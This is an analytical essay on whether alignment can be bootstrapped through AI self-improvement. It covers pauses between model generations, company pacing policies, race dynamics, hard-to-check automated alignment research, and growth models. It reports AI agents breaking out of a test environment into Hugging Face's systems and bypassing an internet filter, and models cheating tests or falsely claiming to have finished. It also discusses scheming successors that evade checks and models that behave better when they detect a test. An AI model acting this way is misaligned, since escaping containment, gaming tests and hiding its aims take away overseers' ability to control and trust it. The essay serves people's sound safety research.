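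Developers can prepare for this by keeping copies of older systems. If they discover the fault, they could return to GPT-5, the last system they have reason to trust, and use it to train a clean successor. They could also maintain a second line of models, built with a different training process, to look for faults in the first. Both precautions are sensible at any speed, but fast growth makes them harder to use. Going back would mean giving up 11 generations of progress, which a company under pressure might refuse to do, and GPT-5 would have little chance of understanding GPT-16. None of this helps if nobody discovers the fault. A scheming system might go undetected for years, so slow growth doesn't solve the problem either.

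Conitzer objects more broadly to relying on AI to keep its successors aligned. He writes that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms", because building the automated researcher is itself alignment work, and it would be the last that people do. If people have no further involvement, the combined system is either aligned at that point or it isn't. He considers one possible exception, an AI that consults faithful simulations of people, but notes that this is not feasible today. He thinks some automated alignment would be better than none if self-improvement is going to happen anyway, but that relying on it would be a "Hail Mary".

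Conitzer also doubts that people know enough to do that last piece of work well. At an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, his working group listed conditions for allowing recursive self-improvement. These ranged from fixing software security flaws to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concludes that the participants were imagining different outcomes. Some expected a stronger version of today's AI, and others an AI that acts directly in the physical world. The most extreme possibility was an AI whose concepts people cannot follow, in which case asking them for feedback would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

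"Contradiction" seems too strong, since people could do the last piece of alignment work well, but the argument does show that a lot would depend on that work. Fast growth makes this more dangerous because people could lose track of the process before deciding to hand it over. Carlsmith would keep people able to intervene in automated research, which avoids Conitzer's objection as long as they can still recognize a problem in time to act on it.

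### Stopping between generations

The arguments so far leave out a company's ability to slow AI improvement. Unless GPT-6 escapes human control, it can't train GPT-7 until OpenAI gives it the chips. So even if AI could improve itself extremely quickly, the company could stop after each generation and check the result.

Suppose GPT-6 can build a successor 7.5 points more capable in 18 days, and OpenAI then waits 182 days before starting the next one. Progress averages less than 14 points a year, the capability gap between each model and its successor stays small, and staff have six months for each check. Pausing in this way is the most convincing answer to the claim that bootstrapping must fail once AI can improve itself quickly. It is a weaker answer to the claim that slow growth is necessary, because the pause works by slowing growth.

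Companies have some control over the direction of AI progress as well as its speed. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes one point of Pachocki's essay as an admission that companies can steer progress and have so far mostly steered it toward recursive self-improvement. Ord lists restrictions that companies or governments could adopt, including limits on how much capability may grow in a month, pauses at specified capability levels, and bans on certain methods.

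Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested a simpler rule in a post that Willison (2026) quoted in June. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. Howard argued that, by definition, the frontier would then stop advancing. But it could still advance if a rival used the top model to build a better one, and the two companies could keep overtaking each other this way. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement, and offered the rule as a challenge to companies that say they do. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its top model for frontier research and trying to prevent others from doing so.

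### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

Pachocki published his essay, "An Alien Mind", on September 6, 2026. According to Kumari, it argues that AI development should move as quickly as confidence in safety allows, and OpenAI expects confidence in its monitoring to increasingly limit the pace. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes his view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’* adds that OpenAI intends to hold back scaling on its own when necessary.

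The principle is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much confidence is enough or whose confidence counts. Pachocki also wants automated research to build the case for each system's safety, as The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* reports. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) ("We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us") argues that this is circular, because if OpenAI can't reliably monitor its models, it has little reason to trust an automated researcher to solve the problem. Scientists have often used tools they did not yet understand, as the commentary acknowledges, but those tools couldn't deliberately mislead them.

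OpenAI had already paused some of its training by then. In July, its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the company had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) states that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

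A broader pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced that it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to earlier incidents and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

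These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop, even in the middle of a race, but weaker evidence that it would stop at the right time for bootstrapping. Bootstrapping needs scheduled pauses, even when every test looks fine. OpenAI acted after its agents had visibly misbehaved, and a scheming successor would try not to give that warning.

Anthropic has moved closer to that position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow capability growth so that safety work can keep up. He distinguished this from halting progress. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying models that weak to learn about the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two, well spent on alignment,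 could greatly reduce the risk. If he's right, the best time to pause is after building a system worth studying, which is what bootstrapping requires.

His plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

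On November 30, Amodei proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). As a first step, Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capability research. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

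The length of the wait makes a large difference. If a new model could build its successor instantly after the wait, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, or 195 points of growth at 7.5 points each. A 60-day wait would limit growth to about 45 points a year, and a 90-day wait to about 30. Training is far from instant, so growth would not reach any of these limits soon. The wait applies only to the newest model, so older ones can continue capability research in the meantime.

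Anthropic's record on pausing is mixed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped the pledge, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, yet a company without a lead is the one most tempted to skip a check. While Amodei was calling for a slower pace in September, METR was finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, as KSL reported.

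In his November essay, Amodei still calls a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Anthropic would learn this or why it would then stop. He also thinks companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

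### When a rival won't wait

A company that stops to check its models may fall behind one that doesn't. Conitzer analyzes this as a game between two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1. Each process that anyone starts does expected damage $r$ to both players. The first player's payoffs are:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
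|---|---|---|
| **Player starts** | $1-2r$ | $1-r$ |
| **Player holds back** | $-r$ | $0$ |

Starting changes a player's own payoff by $1-r$, whatever the rival does. If $r$ is below 1, both players start. If $r$ is also above ½, both end up worse off than if neither had started, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With $r=\tfrac34$, for example, each gets −½ instead of 0. If $r$ is above 1, even a selfish player would lose by starting, so neither starts.

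A second process might add no danger, for example if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. If both players start, each then gets $1-r$ instead of $1-2r$. With $r=\tfrac32$, the game is a Stag Hunt, in which each player should do what they expect the rival to do. A player who expects the rival to hold back should hold back too. A player who expects the rival to start should also start, because the danger is already there and starting at least brings the benefit.

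Conitzer illustrates this with two neighbors who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well too, since a fire on either side would burn down the whole house. He suspects people could end up in this situation through habit, because they used to light tiny candles without trouble and now the shops sell only very large ones.

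Companies and governments would need a different remedy for each game. In the Stag Hunt, each company would hold back if it were confident that the other would too, so it might be enough to have evaluators who could confirm that both were holding back. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a company gains by starting even when it knows its rival is holding back, so an agreement needs penalties. In reality there are more than two companies, and each can slow down partially, but the model explains why "they'll do it anyway" can sound reasonable to everyone involved.

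Coordination has some support. Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies ask the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed the letter. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model shows dangerous capabilities. The weakest relies on public pressure, and the next on an agreement between companies. In the third, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. The strongest makes testing and pausing legal requirements.

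A legally required slowdown would need government support. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The commentary on Huxiu similarly complains that a country trying to catch up never will if it slows down. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them wouldn't help bootstrapping much, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

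If only one company slows down, the outcome could even be worse. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* considers a case in which Google DeepMind slows down and Meta overtakes it with a plan even less likely to work than bootstrapping. It favors a coordinated global slowdown, which avoids that problem.

### A company that can keep to its plan

Even without rivals, stopping between generations would take unusual discipline. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* examines a plan in which a company develops weak AI, uses it to find ways of aligning stronger AI, and increases the AI's power carefully. The essay argues that many things could go wrong for non-technical reasons. Careful work is slow and annoying, and employees who doubt the danger will look for ways around the rules. Warning signs may be subtle, so it's hard to know when to stop.

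Good intentions don't make an organization reliable in this sense. In a comment under the essay, its author recalls asking someone whether Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the website LessWrong, would be an adequate organization to develop advanced AI. The author did not consider it a high-reliability organization, but the other person said yes and seemed to be judging organizations by their general trustworthiness rather than by the specific skills the job requires. The essay's example of acquiring such skills is a group of five hospitals in Iowa that reported far fewer serious safety failures after years of changes to its management and culture. An AI company that starts such changes only after it has a dangerous model will probably be too late.

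A pause with no fixed end is especially hard to manage because the engineers still need work. Telling them to do nothing is demoralizing, and inventing other tasks for them takes up their managers' scarce time. If managers just ask the engineers to find something useful to do, some will go back to making the model more capable.

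## Why slow growth might not be enough

Suppose OpenAI can keep to its plan without pressure from rivals. Suppose also that GPT-6 is only slightly more capable than GPT-5, and that the staff spend a full year checking it well. If slow growth is enough for bootstrapping, they should end up with an aligned GPT-6, or at least discover that it isn't aligned.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, argues that GPT-5 and the staff might fail to align GPT-6 without anyone noticing. In this scenario, GPT-5 honestly does its best and people review the work, but together they produce a convincing safety assessment of a misaligned system. The paper leaves aside the possibility that GPT-5 is scheming and sabotages the research. It also leaves aside the possibility that GPT-5 and the staff find no way to align GPT-6, since they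 would then know that they had failed.

### Tasks on which people approve wrong answers

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, experts reliably agree on whether the answer is right. A fuzzy task has no such clear test, but people may still judge it well, just as they can recognize a bus in a picture without being able to define what makes it one. The problem is hard-to-check tasks, which are the fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge.

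Progress is harder to measure in alignment research than in capability research. Researchers can't safely give a system the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as answers on honesty tests, signals inside the network, or the behavior of weaker models. Someone then has to judge how strong a good result on a substitute is as evidence that the system wouldn't do serious harm if it had the chance.

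Even routine jobs require judgments like this. In automated red teaming, one AI looks for situations in which another misbehaves. The first AI has to decide which misbehavior to look for, how to construct the situation, how to interpret an ambiguous response and what to report. Early in the automation, people would still set the targets and judge overall safety. Later, the AI systems would invent the measures and write much of the assessment, while people would act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

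The paper gives the aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists thought light traveled, as an example of a whole field's judgment going wrong. Most physicists accepted it without good evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics recovered because physicists kept testing their theories with experiments, and a wrong theory of light did no irreversible damage in the meantime. Psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, has corrected itself less well. In alignment, researchers might discover that a safety assessment was mistaken by deploying a misaligned system.

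### Errors that people and AI both miss

Human researchers would also get some hard-to-check tasks wrong, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder for people to catch.

One reason slow growth might not be enough is the way people train the AI. If they reward research that looks right to them, they remove the errors they notice and leave the ones they don't. Suppose GPT-5's work contains 100 statistical errors and 100 errors of interpretation, and reviewers catch 90% of the statistical errors but only 10% of the others. They catch half of all the errors. If training then eliminates the kinds of mistakes they caught and no others, 10 statistical errors and 90 errors of interpretation remain. The same reviewers would catch only 18% of those, and their earlier success would make them overconfident.

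AI systems also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. The paper imagines an AI researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can see the name. A reviewer could spot that, but everyone might miss a subtler leak. Models can sometimes recognize who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice. Suppose GPT-5 writes 10,000 scenarios to test whether GPT-6 will steal data. The staff read a hundred of them and find them realistic. GPT-6 recognizes GPT-5's style, infers that it is being tested, and behaves better than it would with real users. Other copies of GPT-5 review the scenarios and find nothing odd, because they would have written them the same way. The test results are nearly worthless, even though GPT-5 hasn't lied to anyone.

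Human reviewers may be unable to follow some arguments, however much time they have. A method for aligning a superhuman system might depend on concepts that no person has, or on rules of thumb that an AI learned from patterns across vast amounts of data.

Another problem is that AI systems could write far more papers than people can read carefully, which would pressure reviewers to hurry even if the company isn't in a race. A year may be too little time to check the work if GPT-5 does a century's worth of research in it. Copies of one model also share their weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same errors.

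Current models already make many errors. According to developers' figures cited in the paper, when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. People can catch most mistakes of this sort fairly easily. The prediction that later mistakes will be much harder to catch is plausible but unconfirmed, and the paper doesn't estimate how often an undetected error would ruin an assessment.

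Errors could also spread through the metrics that AI systems design. In the experiments with Claude agents on weak-to-strong training, people chose the metric and the agents tried to raise it. If GPT-5 designed the metric instead, a flaw in it would affect every later study that used it.

### Ten papers with one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example in which an AI writes ten papers, each with some evidence that the AI's successor isn't scheming. All ten papers rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

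Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the staff start out thinking that there is a 20% chance GPT-6 is scheming. Each study is certain to have a reassuring result if it isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of one if it is. All ten results are reassuring. If the studies are independent, the chance that GPT-6 is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5^{10}}{0.2 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.8} \approx 0.0002.$$

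Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten studies would have been reassuring whether or not GPT-6 was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 40:

$$\frac{0.2 \times (0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1)}{0.2 \times (0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1) + 0.8} \approx 0.025.$$

Ignoring the theory that the studies share makes the risk look a hundred times smaller than it is. Another thousand studies based on that theory would lower the risk only to about 2.4%. A company could spend years collecting such evidence and gain almost nothing, so a single good test of the theory would be worth more.

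Nobody has a list of all the shared assumptions. Some are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others are shared across a whole group of papers, even though no two of them seem related. The assumptions can also change from one generation to the next. If GPT-6 learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. The staff could ask GPT-5 to choose a few decisive papers so that there was less to combine, but they would then have to trust its choice, which is also hard to check.

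### Training and testing AI on hard-to-check work

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make AI reliable at these tasks, and neither is ready. One is to train it on similar tasks that people can score and rely on the skill to transfer. Suppose the staff want GPT-5 to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because both tasks require understanding what drives a model's behavior. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, GPT-5 may only learn to predict their results. And the staff can't measure whether the skill transferred unless they can already tell a good experiment from a bad one.

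The other is scalable oversight, which helps people check difficult work through methods such as AI debate or splitting a task into smaller questions. Some of the smaller questions will still require judgment. For example, experts could disagree about how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to GPT-6. Splitting the task is worthwhile as long as the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. But combining the answers is harder, because each is a probability and they depend on one another. Existing methods don't handle this well. Safety engineers have proposed mapping the dependencies with diagrams called Bayesian belief networks, which may help with those that people know about.

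The paper also proposes experiments on tasks with known answers. Researchers could test which methods help non-experts judge questions that only experts can normally judge. They could also use research projects that finished after a model's training data ended, or have one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses AI to look for them. More unusually, an AI could replace a large body of research with a few new studies. A second AI would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies, and its accuracy would show how well they summarize the research. People would have fewer studies to check and fewer dependencies to trace.

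*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, an essay about a related paper, describes a simpler test in which safety researchers receive faulty work from an AI without knowing it is faulty. If they miss simple flaws, they will probably miss complicated ones. The author thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form, though something similar might. The essay also warns that people may become complacent if the first handovers of research to AI go well. A long, slow series of generations could increase that complacency. If GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8 all passed the same tests, the staff would probably trust the tests more, even if the tests had a blind spot from the beginning.

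### Problems that time does not reveal

Wentworth (2022), in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, argues more broadly that being able to try things and fix whatever goes wrong doesn't make alignment much easier in a slow takeoff. The main example is the top-rated new portable air conditioner on Amazon, which had 4.7 stars out of 5. Its single hose blew hot air out of the window, and warm outdoor air flowed into the rest of the house to replace it. Buyers were happy because the space in front of the machine felt cool. Only four of 104 reviews gave it one star, and none mentioned the incoming hot air. Wentworth argues that buyers wouldn't notice the problem even after a few more years of use.

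On this view, developers will probably fix the alignment problems they can see, whatever the speed of takeoff. The dangerous problems are hidden ones, where an AI might learn to do what looks good to people instead of what is good, or might behave well in training and differently elsewhere. Stronger optimization makes the first problem worse because the AI gets better at producing things that only look good.

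Christiano disputed the air conditioner example. He argued that a single hose reduces efficiency by perhaps 25 to 30%, that many buyers may reasonably accept this for convenience, and that official US efficiency ratings already account for the incoming air. After a long exchange and a test of the machine, Wentworth accepted a summary that put the loss at about 40% on paper.

*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* describes how Wentworth tested the air conditioner with and without a second hose made of cardboard. The prediction, published in advance, was that the second hose would increase the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors by at least 50%. The actual increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with the fan on high. But even with the machine off, the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors, probably because of cooler rooms next to it, so most of the measured difference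 didn't come from the machine. Compared with the temperature when the machine was off, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F. Wentworth cautions that readers should be suspicious of this analysis because it wasn't part of the published plan.

The experiment supports both sides. Even with a plan published in advance, Wentworth chose a measure that didn't capture what it was supposed to, which is the mistake Bowkis and colleagues expect in alignment research. But one more trial, with the machine off, exposed the mistake, so repeated testing can reveal hidden problems if someone thinks to include the right comparison.

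Understanding can also reveal a problem without any trial. Wentworth had bought a single-hose air conditioner years earlier and knew something was wrong when he opened the box and found no second hose. Other people used theirs and never found out. Wentworth thinks mathematical tools for understanding the inside of an AI might reveal problems that watching its behavior never would. On this view, extra time is useful for developing those tools, but extra time with weak AI systems adds little.

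In the discussion that followed, one reader argued that slow growth doesn't have to reveal every problem to be valuable, because more time improves the odds if there is any chance it would reveal the last fatal ones. Wentworth answered that it would be a miracle if trial and error could find every fatal problem. If there are ten potentially fatal problems, and each has an independent 80% chance of being one that trial and error can reveal, the chance of finding all ten is at most about 11%, no matter how long the trial and error continues. With only two such problems, the limit is 64%.

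Extra time has some value in both cases, but that doesn't show that slow growth is enough. We would also need a reason to think developers will find all the fatal problems in the time they have, and nobody has given one.

Another of Wentworth's reasons for doubting that AI could help with the hard parts was that by the time it was good enough at alignment research, it would be good enough at AI research in general to set off a fast takeoff. This reason doesn't apply if growth stays slow after AI reaches that level. Capable AI systems would then have a long time to look for problems that people hadn't noticed, though they might share people's blind spots.

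### Whether checking is easier than inventing

Critics also object that a developer who doesn't know how to align an AI can't tell whether an AI's work on alignment is any good. The usual reply is that checking work is often easier than producing it.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* responds with a counterexample from computing. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no single method can determine for every program whether it will stop. The essay argues that verification usually seems easier than generation because people consider only problems whose answers are easy to check.

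One commenter replied that the person who checks the work can insist on something easy to check. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings you one that is 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of getting better instruments. Similarly, a developer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Many websites already do something like this by having users write in a simple formatting language instead of HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to be sure that HTML is harmless. OpenAI could likewise reject any research from GPT-5 that its staff couldn't follow. It would lose some good ideas, and it would be stuck if nobody could follow the only good solution.

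Work is harder to check when someone may have hidden a flaw in it. A person who writes a secure program can keep it simple, but someone who checks a stranger's program has to consider every place a hole could be. The same commenter pointed out that people can usually confirm a hole once someone shows it to them. In a contest for programs that look innocent but do something malicious, laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly easily after an explanation.

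Another participant pointed out that the staff can keep asking GPT-5 for problems and fixing them, but eventually GPT-5 finds nothing more. The staff then have to decide whether any problems remain, and GPT-5's earlier successes are only indirect evidence that none do.

Whether checking is easier therefore depends on the work:

| Work | Is checking easier than inventing? |
|---|---|
| A complete formal proof | Yes, because software can check every step. |
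| A specific flaw that an AI has reported | Usually, because people can reproduce the failure. |
| An experimental result | Often, but repeating the experiment may not show that it measures the wrong thing. |
| A program that should have no hidden holes | Often not, because one missed hole is enough. |
| An overall safety assessment | Probably not, because it depends on judgment and on the absence of hidden flaws. |

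The objection doesn't apply equally to all alignment research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental research, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. The objection applies much more strongly to the final decision about GPT-6. The staff can reject a thousand weak papers without much harm, but they need to be right that no serious flaw remains in the system they approve.

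### When the system is scheming

Scheming is a separate problem because a scheming model's errors are deliberate, but an honest mistake can lead to it. If an honest GPT-5 overestimated the safety of GPT-6, the staff could put a scheming GPT-6 in charge of assessing GPT-7.

Slow growth gives people more time to catch a scheming system making a mistake. But if developers slow down by taking smaller steps, they also create more successors that the system can pass its aims to. Covering 60 points on a capability index takes eight generations of 7.5 points each, or 20 generations of three points each. Suppose GPT-6 is scheming, every successor inherits its aims, and each generation's checks have an independent 10% chance of exposing them. The aims then go undetected through eight rounds of checks about 43% of the time, and through 20 rounds about 12%.

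The extra rounds help because each is another chance to discover the scheme. If the staff run the same tests each time and those tests can't detect it, 20 rounds are no better than one, and every system in the company eventually shares the fault. Later systems are also more capable, so they may be better at hiding the scheme.

With more rounds, scheming is also more likely to arise at some point, unless smaller steps lower the risk in each round enough to compensate.

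A company can keep the same eight steps and spend longer on each, using the extra time to develop a different kind of test for each generation. That seems better than dividing the same growth into many more generations, as long as a gap of 7.5 points is safe.

### Warnings, repeated trials and recoverable mistakes

Weaker systems often misbehave in ways that people can see. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models sometimes state bad intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Slow growth leaves more time to learn from such systems before stronger ones replace them.

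Even if Wentworth is right that the hidden problems matter most, people don't reliably fix the obvious ones either. In a comment on *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, Steven Byrnes compared an AI that copies itself across the internet and causes blackouts to a virus that spreads through the population. Both are obvious problems, but people haven't solved the problem of viruses in thousands of years, or even adopted some of the obvious precautions. Wentworth accepted this as a fair point.

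Experience with weak systems can also create false confidence. Another commenter worried that researchers would find a method that works well on weak models, conclude that part of alignment is easy, and see the method fail only as AI approached superintelligence. Methods for detecting deception are especially likely to fail this way, because a more capable system can hide from the tools that caught its predecessors. Someone else replied that early experiments are still better than none, since people are bad at getting things right through theory alone. Both points seem right, and a developer could act on them by treating a method's success on GPT-5 as a reason to test it again on GPT-6.

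Slow growth gives researchers time to run more experiments in sequence. Suppose a wrong safety assessment will become irreversible once AI has gained another 30 points, and each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the last. At 15 points of growth a year, researchers have two years and can run 24 experiments. At 150 points a year, they have about ten weeks and can run two. With 24 experiments, they could plant errors in GPT-5's research, see which ones reviewers miss, change the review process and try again.

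Slow growth also gives the staff more time during which they can recover from mistakes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could still contain them, pause some of its training and strengthen its controls. That might not be possible with a much more capable system. Slow growth delays the first generation for which the effects of a wrong assessment would be irreversible, but the staff may not know in advance which generation that will be.

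## What makes AI self-improvement speed up or level off

How long developers can still recover from mistakes depends partly on whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI does most of the research. As in Bostrom's equation, progress speeds up when research effort grows faster than the difficulty of further improvement. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so progress can slow down even if AI does all the research.

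Economists have studied the same contest in other technologies for decades, and most mathematical models of AI self-improvement borrow their equations.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Ord starts from a common equation of this kind:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^r$$

Here $A$ measures how good AI is, $t$ is time, and $dA/dt$ is how fast $A$ is rising. The positive constant $k$ sets the general pace, and the exponent $r$ sets how strongly today's AI contributes to further progress. If $r$ is 0, better AI does not change the pace. If $r$ is 1, an AI that is twice as good improves twice as fast.

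The exponent also determines whether $A$ takes more or less time to double as it grows. Each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before:

| $r$ | Kind of growth | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same amount every year | twice as long as the last |
| 0.5 | between linear and exponential | 41% longer than the last |
| 1 | exponential | the same as the last |
| 1.5 | faster than exponential | 29% shorter than the last |
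| 2 | faster than exponential | half as long as the last |

If $r$ is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects AI to reach infinity, since something would stop the real process first, but the equation could still describe a large part of the growth before then.

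If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes this outcome as a "software fizzle". Software progress could then keep accelerating only if the supply of computing power also kept accelerating.

### When AI supplies the researchers

To see what determines $r$, it helps to look at how research works. The economist Charles Jones proposed this model in 1995:

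$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

For AI, $A$ now means efficiency, or how much work an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. The other symbols are:

- $L$ is the number of researchers.
- $\delta$ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- $\lambda$, which is at most 1, reflects the loss from crowding researchers together, since some duplicate each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 62% faster.
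- $\beta$, which is above 0, reflects the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by 29% each time $A$ doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth always slows in this model. Jones suggested that technology has kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, has grown.

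AI changes this because better software adds to the workforce. If $C$ is the amount of computing power for running AI researchers, and AI does all the research, then $L=CA$. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta (CA)^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}=\delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If computing power stays fixed, $\delta C^{\lambda}$ is a constant, so this is the first equation again with

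$$r=1+\lambda-\beta.$$

Growth is therefore faster than exponential if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. With $\lambda=0.7$ and $\beta=0.5$, $r$ is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If $\beta$ is instead 0.9, meaning ideas get harder to find more quickly, $r$ is 0.8 and progress slows down, even though AI does all the research in both cases.

In this model, doubling $A$ lets OpenAI run twice as many copies of GPT-5 on the same chips, but it doesn't produce GPT-6. Ord calls this a labor explosion. AI could also use its labor to build more intelligent systems, so the model may understate how far self-improvement could go. For bootstrapping, extra copies of a trusted system widen the capability gap only if they build something smarter.

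### Estimates of the return to research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They use $r$ for the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total amount of research ever done doubles once. We write it as $q$ because $r$ already stands for a different quantity here.

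The two are related. When efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate in Jones's model, $L^{\lambda}$ must grow as fast as $A^{\beta}$, which means that

$$q=\frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

Both $r$ and $q$ are above 1 when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, but their values can differ. With $\lambda=0.7$ and $\beta=0.5$, $r$ is 1.2 and $q$ is 1.4. Comparing estimates therefore requires checking whether each one is of $r$ or $q$.

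Researchers can estimate $q$ from past data without measuring crowding and difficulty separately. Eth and Davidson compared the rate of software progress in several fields of computing with the growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, so $q$ is probably above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their range as 1 to 4, with no central estimate, alongside estimates by Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Erdil and colleagues:

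| Estimate of $q$ | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

These differences affect whether successive doublings get faster or slower, and by how much. Suppose crowding is negligible ($\lambda=1$), so each doubling takes $2^{1/q-1}$ times as long as the last, and the first doubling takes six months. If $q$ is 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 months. If $q$ is 1.2, they would take more than four and a half years. If $q$ is 0.83, each doubling would take longer than the last.

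### Ord's theorem on generation time

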